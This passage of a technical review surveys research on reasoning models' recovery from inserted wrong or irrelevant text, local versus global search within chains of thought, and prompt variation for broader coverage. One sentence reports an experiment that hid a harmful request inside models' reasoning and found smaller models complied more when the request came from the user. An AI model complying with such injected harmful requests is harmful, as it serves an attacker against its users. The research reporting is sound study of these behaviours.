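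Recovery rates varied widely around these averages. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time on the mathematics questions, while AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest benchmark score in mathematics, recovered 33.4% of the time and LIMO-32B 29.3%. The inserted passage was about a different question and didn't need to contain any errors, so a model that failed to recover had lost track of its own question rather than accepted a false step.

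Yang, Lee and colleagues used an even harsher test in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), placing the unhelpful text before any of the model's own reasoning. Five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, had to continue from empty rambling, reasoning about an irrelevant question, a solution to a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. Accuracy fell in every case, and it fell most after irrelevant passages, wrong solutions and complete solutions to the altered question.

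When Yang and colleagues asked the models to classify the same passages instead of continuing them, the models identified most irrelevant ones correctly. Evidently, a model that can recognise a bad beginning won't always abandon it. With wrong solutions, the models had trouble recognising the bad beginning at all, and were much worse at judging these solutions than at solving the questions.

The wrong solutions in this test were also complete. They came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and usually ended with a final answer, after which a model is most likely to stop. The recovery rate is therefore low partly because the solutions were already finished. A model given a single wrong step would still have most of the problem left to solve.

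### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much of the text is wrong and how much sound reasoning precedes it. Even in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, which found the most recovery, an early change of subject did serious harm, while a single false step did very little. On the logic questions, adding the word "Wait" after an unrelated opening inserted 10% of the way through the chain raised their recovery measure by an average of 20.5 percentage points. The measure can't exceed 100%, so it must have averaged below 80% without the added word. Adding "Wait" after a wrong step at the same point raised the measure by only 0.9 points.

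It's less clear how much it matters whether the model wrote the error itself. Von Recum and colleagues let one model start a chain and, after an insertion, had another continue it. These are the resulting recovery scores:

| Model that continued the chain | Beginning by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Beginning by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Beginning by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
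| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

Changing the beginning made a difference of about three points at most, while changing the model that continued it made a difference of more than 25. So a chain by another model isn't much of an obstacle in itself. But these beginnings came from chains that were correct apart from the insertion, and the result may not hold for errors that a model is likely to accept as correct. A model's own uncorrected errors are likely to be of that kind. A fair comparison would give one model both its own wrong steps and wrong steps it didn't write, matched for length, question and position in the chain, but none of these experiments does that.

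Model size has no consistent effect on recovery. Larger models recovered better from von Recum and colleagues' short insertions, but Yang and colleagues found that they recovered worse from short irrelevant passages, in three families of models. In Li and Goyal's mathematics test, recovery fell with size in the Qwen3 family, from 98.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 85.9% at 8 billion and 71.8% at 32 billion. Among Qwen models trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, it rose with size from 60.6% to 73.5%, then fell to 69.8% in the largest model. Larger models are probably better at detecting false steps, but they may also be better at continuing whatever text they are given.

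Training seems to matter more than size. Li and Goyal tested a small DeepSeek-R1 distillation and two versions of it with added reinforcement learning. The original recovered from distractions 60.6% of the time, compared with 82.4% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 88.0% for DeepMath-1.5B. In controlled training runs, they found that models trained on another model's reasoning chains inherited its weakness at recovering, even when every chain was correct. This makes sense if a model learns to recover mainly from examples of recovery.

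Better recovery from distractions doesn't imply better recovery from a model's own mistakes. Kim and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same original model, using medium-difficulty questions from the dataset used to train DeepScaleR-1.5B. Overall accuracy rose, but the drop after a wrong beginning grew from 12.0 to 16.9 points. The two training runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, returning to the question after an interruption could well be a separate skill from finding a flaw in one's own argument.

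A right beginning can have less effect than a wrong one, apparently because a beginning strongly influences which of its abilities a model uses but adds little to them. Li and Goyal also gave weaker models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. With this help, none of the weaker models solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics questions that they had solved at most once in eight attempts. Kim and colleagues' right beginnings helped much more, but on questions the model could already solve some of the time.

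### Adding "Wait"

The simplest remedy is to add a word of doubt and let the model continue. Its effect depends on what precedes it. On von Recum and colleagues' logic questions, it added 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B at the earliest insertion point and 0.3 points for QwQ-32B. Yang and colleagues appended "But wait, let me think again" and saw large gains after wrong solutions and after complete solutions to an altered question, but small gains after the other passages. Even with the large gains, the models were far less accurate than when they were given only the question.

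Jeon and colleagues inserted "Wait", "Hmm", unrelated words such as "turtle", and explicit instructions to try a different way into the model's own failed runs. The success rates were similar for all of these insertions and close to those without any insertion.

A likely reason for the difference is that a reasoning model already writes "wait" many times in a long chain, so one more changes little. A complete wrong solution that stops at its final answer ends with no sign of doubt, so adding "wait" can restart the reasoning.

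### Starting a new turn

Jeon and colleagues had more success when they delivered the same words as a new message from the user. One small network estimated which runs had failed, and another, trained to select the points from which new replies most often ended correctly, chose where to cut them. They kept the part of the failed run before the cut, closed the model's reply there, added the message "Resolve this concisely." and let the model write a new reply.

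Sampling 16 runs per question and repairing each suspect run once gave an average accuracy of 55.3% over four models and six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for plain sampling of 32 runs. Inserting the instruction into the model's own reasoning helped less, even when the researchers trained a separate network to choose the cuts. Under the same length limit, keeping a failed run up to the chosen cut and repairing it from there also worked better than starting again from the question.

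Jeon and colleagues argue that the model treats inserted words as part of its own reasoning but treats a user's message as an outside instruction. Another finding by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this. When they hid a harmful request in the model's reasoning, the smallest models were the least likely to comply. When the request came from the user, however, smaller DeepSeek-R1 distillations were more likely to comply than larger ones.

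However, a good part of the gain probably comes from finishing within the length limit. The instruction asks for a concise reply, and it worked better than the other wordings Jeon and colleagues tried. For one of the models, a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, the new reply began with an empty thinking section, so the model went straight to its solution. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 5.8% to 43.8%. When Jeon and colleagues doubled the length limit, the average gain for the two smaller Qwen3 models fell to about 5 points, and when they tripled it, plain sampling did as well or slightly better. The DeepSeek distillation kept a gain of 7.0 points. A new turn can clearly redirect a chain, but most of the Qwen3 models' apparent traps disappeared without one when the length limit was high enough.

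### Training on failed beginnings

Kim and colleagues trained the model to recover from wrong beginnings. For each of the 2,147 easy questions, they placed the beginning of a wrong run after the question and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from there. They did this because ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model little on easy questions. If all 16 attempts are right, they all earn the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish good reasoning from bad. When the model starts from a beginning with a 50% success rate, its attempts earn different rewards, and it can learn from the difference.

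Training on questions with wrong beginnings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5% when the model was tested from the question alone. Training on the same questions without the wrong beginnings gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%. A second round of training with new failures raised the average to 45.0%.

The training also made wrong beginnings less harmful. After 30% of a wrong run, accuracy fell by 6.5 points instead of 12.0, and by only 3.3 points in a simpler version of the training that cut every wrong run halfway. The first 30% of a right run also raised accuracy less, by about 12 points instead of 20. Kim and colleagues describe this as a mild trade-off, but to a large extent it follows from the averaging rule. Each model continued its own runs, and both effects grow with the same variance,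 so both shrink when the beginning determines less of the outcome. The training cut the share determined by the 30% mark from about 32% to between 16% and 19%, in a single small model and only on mathematics.

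## Whether one chain of thought searches locally or globally

A model can fix a mistake in one step by redoing that step, but if its whole method is wrong, it needs a different one. To find one without starting again, it has to search within the same chain of thought. Local search moves from the current candidate solution to similar ones, while global search covers distinct strategies, whether or not they resemble the current candidate.

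### A puzzle with two strategies

In the 24 game, the player must use each of four numbers once to make 24, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. Suppose the numbers are 2, 8, 12 and 13. One strategy is to add and subtract all four. Another is to set 8 aside and make 3 from the other numbers, since 8 × 3 = 24. The second strategy works because 2 + 13 − 12 = 3.

The first strategy can't work because adding and subtracting the four numbers always gives an odd total. The numbers add up to 35, so subtracting some of them instead gives $35-2s$, where $s$ is the sum of the subtracted numbers. A model could try 12 + 13 + 2 − 8 = 19, write "wait", try 12 + 13 − 2 − 8 = 15, write "alternatively", and continue for thousands of tokens. It would still be searching locally, and after 16 combinations of signs it could only repeat itself.

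*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows how two models handled this puzzle. QwQ-32B wrote that it might need a different combination, but it cycled through the same two expressions about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times, yet it ended with the correct 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). So neither a "wait" nor a repeated attempt reliably predicts whether a chain will change strategy.

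Researchers have to define a change of strategy before they can count how often one happens. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave its human annotators worked examples. In one, the chain changes its method by dropping prime factorisation for the Euclidean algorithm, which finds common divisors by repeated division. In another, the chain solves a pair of equations using Vieta's formulas throughout, so its method doesn't change.

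A change isn't always an improvement. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) analyses a simple model of switching, in which a first attempt uses approach $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and succeeds with probability $\theta_i$. After a failure there is one more attempt, with the same approach or another. For two approaches, switching after every failure changes the chance of success by

$$\pi_1(1-\theta_1)(\theta_2-\theta_1)+\pi_2(1-\theta_2)(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

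Suppose a model gets two attempts at the puzzle. It starts by adding and subtracting 80% of the time, which never works, and by looking for factors 20% of the time, which works half the time. If it uses the same approach for both attempts, it solves the puzzle 15% of the time, compared with 50% if it switches after a failure. But if adding and subtracting worked half the time and looking for factors only 10% of the time, switching would lower the success rate from 64% to 55%. Local search, which here means staying with the same approach, is therefore a fault only when that approach is worse than the alternatives.

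### What systematic exploration requires

Lu and colleagues describe a problem as a set of states, a rule for which state can directly follow which, a starting state and one or more goals. A state here is what the solver has worked out so far, such as a partial expression, and has nothing to do with activations. A chain explores systematically if it meets three conditions:

- It is valid, meaning that every step obeys the rule. Using the 8 twice would break it.
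- It is effective, meaning that it reaches at least one goal.
- It contains only necessary states. Each one must help to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end.

These conditions describe efficient success and don't require global search. A chain can meet all of them after considering a single strategy, if it goes straight to 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). A chain that ruled out ten strategies but ran out of tokens before the eleventh would fail, because it never reached a goal.

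The paper lists eight kinds of failure in three classes. In invalid exploration, a chain leaves the bounds of the problem, skips a required part, or backtracks to the wrong point. In unnecessary exploration, it returns to old states or loops, as QwQ did. In evaluation errors, it miscalculates, uses outdated information, or draws a conclusion that contradicts its own work. Only some of these failures involve confinement. Looping keeps a chain in one place, but a miscalculation can spoil a search of any breadth. Lu and colleagues also saw models abandon a promising approach halfway for an unrelated one, which is the opposite of being stuck, but they found this hard to define and measure.

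Their argument about depth starts from a tree of two-way choices with $m$ solutions at the bottom, $d$ levels down. A careful search visits every branch and always succeeds. A search that sometimes skips a branch succeeds with probability

$$p = 1-\big(1-q^{\,d-1}\big)^m$$

where $q$ is the chance of not skipping the branch that matters at a given level. With $q=0.9$, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
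|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

This careless search would look almost perfect on a benchmark whose problems have many solutions and go no deeper than ten levels. Its accuracy would probably start to fall at a shallower depth than the formula predicts, because the formula treats the solutions as independent, while a search that skips a branch near the top loses every solution below it. But any constant risk of error per level, such as the risk of an arithmetic slip, gives a curve of this shape, so a sharp fall with depth is not in itself evidence of local search.

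To test the argument, Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them repeated. The models were two distillations of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. All of them found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, and the share fell faster for the smaller models. The task measures thoroughness but hardly tests whether a model can change strategy, since a single method produces the whole list. Length may also matter, because seven different items have 5,040 orderings, and writing them out at one token per item takes about 35,000 tokens, more than the 32,768 that the three smallest models could use.

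All six models are more than a year old. Studies of newer models still find shallow or repetitive search, but they also find large differences between models.

### Search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other on a 4-by-9 board. Players may take any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. They analysed 9,696 chains of thought from the 14 models whose full chains they could obtain, because the other models' providers release only summaries.

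GPT-5 converted each chain into a tree. Each square the model considered for its next move started a new branch, with the opponent's possible replies one level below, and so on. A new direction was therefore any square not yet considered as a first move. This counts two squares that block the same line as two directions, even though the plan is the same. The extraction was quite reliable. On 140 chains that a person had also transcribed, the tree had the right depth 98.6% of the time and the right number of first moves 87.9% of the time.

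The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, with a mean of 1.78. A ply is one move by one player. An earlier study estimated that human players of the same game look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and further as they gain expertise. That study inferred depth by fitting a model of planning to people's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues read it from text, so the difference in method could explain some of the gap.

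Models that considered more first moves won more games. After controlling for breadth, depth did not predict the win rate. But with only 14 data points and a correlation between depth and breadth, a small effect of depth would be easy to miss.

The written lookahead also seems to have had little influence on the move. Chen and colleagues compared two rules for predicting a model's choice from its tree. The shallow rule scored the position immediately after each candidate move, while the deep rule worked back from the deepest positions in the tree, assuming best play by both sides. The shallow rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one rule was right, it was the shallow rule 1,236 times and the deep rule 512 times.

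They then removed paragraphs from three models' chains of thought and had the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, so the text does affect the move. Removing the largest rejected branch changed the choice in at most 1.2% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs that mentioned no moves beyond the model's own first move, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Also putting back paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

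Chen and colleagues conclude that models write down deep lookahead but don't act on it. However, their experiment doesn't rule out an indirect effect. A paragraph describing a square as the strongest option mentions only a first move, but it may state the result of the lookahead that came before it. If so, restoring that paragraph also restores the result, and the lookahead had already influenced the model's choice when the model wrote the paragraph.

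These chains thus show fairly well which moves a model considered in writing, but they are a poor guide to how much each move counted. A model may also search without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs some of its layers repeatedly instead of writing out steps. In 32% of cases, the model dropped its leading answer for another, and these changes improved accuracy. Most models don't have this design, but the result suggests that a tree extracted from text may miss part of the search.

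### A questioning game

*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records a model's search through a questioning game. The model sees the research problem of a recent machine learning paper and has up to 100 yes-or-no questions to work out the paper's solution. Gemma-4-31B, which has the full paper, answers them. Every ten questions, the model writes its best guess, and a panel of three models scores it from 1 to 10. All three judges also play the game, but each favoured its own model family by only about 0.2 to 0.3 points. The model writes each question afresh from the problem and all previous questions and answers, so a game is a series of turns rather than one long chain. The advantage is that each question is an action, so the record includes every question the model asked, though it may have considered others.

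Gao and colleagues built 1,200 search trees, one for each of six models on each of 200 papers. GPT-6 Astra classified each question as either a follow-up to an earlier question or one attached directly to the research problem. Only questions attached directly to the problem counted as new directions.

| Search pattern | Models | New directions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Stays too long with a direction | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5.2–5.5 |
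| Balanced | GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2–8.2 |
| Jumps too often | GPT-OSS-120B | 13.7 |

The three balanced models also had the three best scores. After DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned that one paper used statistics of a model's weights to set a numerical scale, it spent dozens of questions guessing which statistic, an extreme example of local search. Even the narrowest models tried about five directions per game, but they asked most of their questions in one direction and seldom left it after a "no", which was their problem.

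GPT-OSS-120B left its current branch about 30% of the time, whatever the answer was. GPT-5.4 used the answers better, asking a direct follow-up after 39% of "yes" answers and 24% of "no" answers.

Gao and colleagues estimate that scores peak at about 8.3 directions, after adjusting for differences between models and between papers. This is a correlation, and how well the game is going could also affect how many directions a model opens. A model has little reason to open new directions after a lucky early question, and plenty when the game is going badly.

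The opening questions had a lasting effect. For each paper, the researchers took a model's best and worst of three games, cut both after 30 questions and had the same model continue each three times. On 73% to 79% of papers, depending on the model, the better opening was still ahead at question 100. The four models in this test didn't include GPT-5.4, the only model that kept improving steadily throughout the game. The researchers also compared extremes, so two ordinary openings would probably differ less.

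The weaker models mainly lacked the ability to propose good questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4.16 after 30 questions on its own, 4.57 when it could choose each question from four of its own proposals, and 5.20 when the four proposals came from four different models. Proposals from several models evidently helped more than several proposals from one model, though some of this gain comes from quality rather than variety, because one of the other models was the much stronger GPT-5.4. The models could also recognise ideas that their own search hadn't produced, since naming the paper's central idea among dozens of others in the prompt raised final scores by up to 1.25 points compared with naming a decoy.

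Human annotators agreed with the scores for the guesses in 91.2% of comparisons, but that figure doesn't cover the trees. Deciding whether a question opens a new direction or follows up an old one takes judgement, and another judge might decide differently.

### Stated and actual exploration

When experiments use numbered or named ingredients, researchers can tell whether a proposal is new without a judge. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) choose experiments from seven datasets with known results. One dataset covers 1,728 versions of a chemical reaction that differ in base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few combinations and then saw how well they worked.

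The researchers scored the novelty of a proposal $x$ by comparing it with the most similar experiment $h$ in the history $H$:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\min_{h\in H}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_i\ne h_i]$$

For the chemical reaction, $N$ is 5, so changing only the solvent of an earlier experiment scores 0.2. Two other measures were how rare the chosen ingredients were in the history and how many were being tried for the first time. All three measures were calculated relative to a random choice from the untested combinations, because fewer novel choices remain as a campaign goes on.

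Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated the intention to explore in each chain of thought from 0 to 1. In total, 92% of the chains mentioned exploring. Yet across 13,550 chains, the stated intention did not correlate with novelty or rarity, and it correlated only weakly with the number of new ingredients. The proposals stayed closer to earlier experiments than those of any statistical method except directed evolution, which is local by design because it changes one component of the best result so far.

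When nearly every chain mentions exploring, there is little variation, so a correlation is hard to detect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same measure showed positive correlations once the models had a tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty.

GPT-5-mini also estimated from each chain how strongly the model favoured each ingredient, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual choices. So a reader can tell from the text what a model is about to try, but not how far that is from what it has already tried. For this reason, Akke and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a lack of ability rather than insincerity. Adding an instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty didn't change any of the exploration measures.

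Without the list of past results in the prompt, models that had the statistical tool chose more uncertain candidates, and their choices matched their stated intentions better. Akke and colleagues conclude that past results in the prompt keep the models' choices close to those results, which they call context-stickiness. If they are right, the starting point confines the search in a fairly literal sense. However, a model without the list has little to go on apart from the tool's recommendations, and the tool can favour uncertain candidates on request, so some of the added exploration may come from the tool. The wider search also didn't reliably find better experiments, and on some datasets staying close to good results may be the right policy.

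### Evidence that models do change strategy

GPT-5.4's play in the questioning game is the best evidence here for a strong model that changes direction and does so at sensible moments. There is also evidence from the full chains of thought of 2026 models. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted strategy switches per 1,000 tokens in three open-weight models, on problems sorted into four levels from easiest (0) to hardest (3):

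| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.86 | 3.41 |

All three models switched more often on harder problems, and the model that switched most also solved the most. Since these are rates, longer chains on hard problems don't explain the increase. But the count relies on keywords, so it would also include switches by the chain that keeps adding and subtracting in the 24 game. On the hardest problems, Kimi switched about once every 290 tokens. That is only a paragraph or two, too short to seriously try most methods on a hard problem, so many of these switches are probably small adjustments or ideas dropped immediately.

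Older models could search much better than they usually did. *Rethinking the Unsolvable* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 on 100 trip-planning problems at the hardest level, with thinking mode on. When the prompt contained example problems with only their answers, Claude solved 4% and Qwen3 solved none. With step-by-step solutions as examples, they solved 26% and 24%. With examples of a search that backs out of dead ends, they solved 40% and 30%. With thinking mode off, the models solved at most 3% in a single attempt with any of these prompts.

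This seriously challenges the view that language models can't search systematically, but it is consistent with the view that the prompt limits them, because the same models failed almost completely when the prompt didn't show them how to proceed. Most of the improvement came from the step-by-step examples, which involved no backtracking. A prompt also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. On an abstract problem about networks, the search examples raised Claude's score from 2% to 31% but Qwen3's only from 0% to 2%.

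Other evidence suggests that models often settle on a strategy early and for poor reasons. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that the strategy a distilled reasoning model chooses depends on irrelevant features of a problem's wording rather than on its structure. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that the leading answer never changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions, though this is weaker evidence about strategy because a model can change its method and keep its answer.

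Outsiders can't count changes of strategy in the chains of thought of the strongest proprietary models, because the companies release only summaries. Gao and colleagues also left out models newer than GPT-5.4, because those might have been trained on the papers. For open models at least, puzzles with a strategy that provably fails would make changes of strategy easier to count. In the 24 game, for example, addition and subtraction alone can't make 24 from four numbers with an odd total, so a chain that never multiplies or divides hasn't changed strategy, however often the word "alternatively" appears in it.

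## What changes when the starting point changes

A model that seldom changes strategy within one chain of thought may still use many strategies if its chains start from different places. To test whether the prompt limits the search, researchers can give a model the same questions and the same number of attempts under two conditions. In one, every attempt starts from the same prompt. In the other, the wording, the first token or a suggested strategy varies between attempts. If the prompt does limit the search, the varied attempts should use strategies that rarely appear in the same-prompt attempts, and should solve questions that those attempts leave unsolved. Parallel chains from one prompt, which Wen and colleagues proposed as a remedy for tunnel vision, can't test this because they all share any limits the prompt imposes.

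### How much of the variety comes from the wording

Suppose wording A of a problem makes the model use strategy X 90% of the time, and wording B makes it use X 20% of the time. With equal numbers of attempts from each, 55% of all attempts use X. The variety of the mixture, in bits, is its entropy, the base-2 logarithm of the effective number of strategies. The mixture has 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two strategies. Wording A alone has 0.47 bits and wording B has 0.72. Subtracting their average leaves the variety that comes from changing the wording:

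$$I=0.99-\frac{0.47+0.72}{2}=0.40\text{ bits}$$

So the wording accounts for 40% of the variety, and ordinary sampling within each wording accounts for the rest. If both wordings led to X 90% of the time, the total would be only 0.47 bits and the wording would account for none of it. The search would then be narrow, and rewording the prompt wouldn't widen it.

Small samples inflate the estimate of the wording's share. With ten attempts per wording, chance differences add about 0.04 bits on average. Researchers can estimate this excess by shuffling the wording labels across attempts and recalculating.

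### Repeated attempts from one prompt

The strongest evidence against confinement is that a model's coverage often keeps rising as it makes more attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. Much smaller models show the same pattern. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematical solutions, solved 41% of GSM8K questions in one attempt at temperature 1.3 and 90% in 64 attempts.

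Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, used a stricter measure, counting only distinct useful results. In molecule design, for example, two molecules with the same core structure count once. They tested four open-weight models on molecule design, software repair, bug finding, medical diagnosis and searching for evidence. Some configurations found most of their useful results in the first few attempts, while others kept finding new ones. In four of the five tasks, the configuration that led after one attempt no longer led at the end of the 5 to 20 attempts allowed.

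Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased the number of useful results in 38 of 40 comparisons. In 25 of these, the quality of single attempts fell. A higher temperature can therefore widen the range of results from the same prompt.

But coverage can also rise without any new strategy, because repeated attempts at one unreliable strategy will eventually succeed. Rising coverage is good evidence that the model isn't stuck with a wrong answer, but researchers have to look at the strategies to find out whether it searched widely.

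### Naming strategies first

In *GuidedSampling*, Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems. Another language model then named the main concept or theorem in each solution. Llama used an average of 2.75 concepts per problem, and on 36% of the problems it used the same one every time. Some of these problems are presumably simple enough to need only one.

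The GuidedSampling method has two phases. The model first names concepts that might help, one at a time, with its earlier suggestions in context. It then writes an equal number of solutions for each concept, with that concept in the prompt. The total is 100 solutions, as with ordinary sampling, but naming the concepts takes a few extra calls.

Averaged over three models, the results were as follows:

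| Benchmark | Concepts, ordinary sampling | Concepts, GuidedSampling | Improvement in pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.54 | 3.66 | 21.8% |
| GPQA | 6.72 | 7.66 | 11.9% |
| HumanEval | 2.66 | 3.87 | 11.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.1% |

The four improvements average 12.0%, but the abstract gives an average of about 21.6% for pass@50 and the caption of the main results gives 16.01% for pass@k, so the size of the overall gain is uncertain. Handa and colleagues also chose the number of concepts that gave the best result on each benchmark, which favours their method.

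The gain in coverage doesn't follow the number of concepts. It was largest on MATH, where that number hardly changed. One possible reason is that the count ignores how evenly the attempts are spread across concepts, so a concept that appears once in 100 attempts counts as much as one that appears 90 times. Another possible reason is that naming a theorem helps the model apply it, even if the model would have used that theorem anyway.

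One of Handa and colleagues' examples, finding the largest value of $(x-y)/(x^4+y^4+6)$, illustrates both. Of 1,000 ordinary attempts, 892 used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which according to the paper consistently led to a wrong answer. Only 77 of 1,000 guided attempts used it. The pooled attempts, sorted by whether they used this inequality, have 1.00 bits of variety. The starting point accounts for 0.56 bits, an even larger share than in the example with wordings A and B.

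However, the inequality suits this problem. It gives $x^4+1+1+1\ge 4|x|$, and the same for $y$, so the denominator is at least $4(|x|+|y|)$. The fraction is therefore at most 1/4, which it reaches at $x=1$, $y=-1$. In the ordinary attempts, the model evidently misapplied a suitable theorem. The guided prompts clearly moved it to other theorems, but the original prompt hadn't prevented it from finding one that works.

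GuidedSampling can also lower performance. Handa and colleagues prove that it raises the success rate of a single attempt if $kP>1$, where $P$ is the probability that the model names a relevant concept and $k$ is the factor by which such a concept multiplies its chance of success. If $k$ is 4, more than a quarter of the concepts must be relevant. Qwen2.5 3B named only 1.13 distinct concepts per HumanEval problem, and its coverage fell. When it used concepts from Llama instead, its coverage was 3.65% higher than with ordinary sampling. Qwen could evidently carry out some strategies that it didn't name, though Llama's concepts may also have contained information that Qwen lacked. GuidedSampling also reduced Qwen's pass@50 by 3.28% on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge where useful concepts are harder to define.

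### Rewording the question and adding ideas

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, made the comparison with several kinds of variation. Most of their tests used GPT-4o-mini, an older model without training for long reasoning. In one set of tests, a language model wrote many short ideas for solving each question, and GPT-4o-mini made each attempt with one of them in its prompt. The table shows the share of questions with at least one right answer in 100 attempts:

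| Test | Question only | Ideas from the model itself | Ideas from GPT-3.5 | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 200 questions | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH, 100 questions | 73% | 76% | 74% | 79% |
| HumanEval, 164 problems | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

The model's own ideas are the most relevant to confinement because they add nothing from outside. They raised coverage in all three tests, but by only three questions on MATH and four on HumanEval. The larger gain on MMLU-Pro is harder to interpret because its questions are multiple-choice, with up to ten options. A hundred random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer, so anything that spreads the answers more widely will raise coverage there.

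Rephrasing the question also raised coverage. On HumanEval, with ten attempts, the best of three rephrasing methods raised it by a relative 6.5% to 13.7%, depending on the model. Translating the question into Chinese and back raised it by 5.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The 6.5% to 13.7% range overstates the gain to expect on new questions, because the best method was chosen after seeing the results.

Adding text to the prompt helps only if the text is relevant. Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of addition, from baking tips to a word-for-word repetition of the question. Coverage was highest with ideas about the question and lower with rephrasings. Baking tips and verbatim repetition didn't help and sometimes did harm. In another test, on 399 basic programming problems, adding nonsense verse gave 81.6%, compared with 82.1% for the plain prompt and 89.9% for varied instructions on how to approach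 the problem.

Ideas from several models raised coverage by 5.9% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 2.0% for one with 72 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more, but the larger model had less room to improve because it already solved 96.3% of the problems. As a share of the problems still unsolved, the gains were much closer, at about 59% and 51%. When the ideas came from the model itself, the gain did shrink, from about half of the unsolved problems for the smaller model to none for the larger.

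### A clearer question or a different strategy

A gain from rewording doesn't by itself show that the model reached a new region. If the original wording is ambiguous, for instance, the model might use the right strategy but misread a number. A clearer version would then raise coverage without changing the strategy.

The shares $\pi_i$ and success rates $\theta_i$ of the strategies in *Know Thy Reasoner* help separate these cases. They give an overall success rate of $\bar\theta=\sum_i\pi_i\theta_i$.

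Suppose strategy X succeeds 10% of the time and strategy Y 50% of the time. Wording A leads the model to X in 90% of attempts and to Y in the rest, so its overall success rate is 14%. Wording B leads to X in only 20% of attempts, which raises the rate to 42%. A third wording leads to X as often as A does, but is so clear that X succeeds 40% of the time, for an overall rate of 41%. Wording B and the third wording would have almost identical coverage curves, although only B changes how often the model chooses each strategy.

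The most direct control is therefore to sort the attempts by strategy, using a rule chosen in advance, and compare success rates within each strategy. If rewording raises the success rate within strategy X without changing the share of attempts that use each strategy, it made the question clearer. If the shares change but the success rates within each strategy stay the same, the rewording changed which strategies the model tried.

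An easier control adds a third condition, in which researchers pick one rewording of each question at random and use it for every attempt. If this does as well as a fresh rewording for every attempt, the gain comes from something the rewordings share, such as clearer text. If fresh rewordings do much better, the success rate depends on which rewording the model gets. Fresh rewordings can't do worse on average, because the coverage formula $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, so only the size of the difference is informative.

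Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 1, 50 or 100 different ideas per HumanEval problem. A single idea gave noticeably lower coverage than 50 or 100. This suggests ideas differ in how much they help, but some difference in this direction was to be expected. They also measured variety by the similarity of the written solutions, so the result doesn't establish how often the strategy changed.

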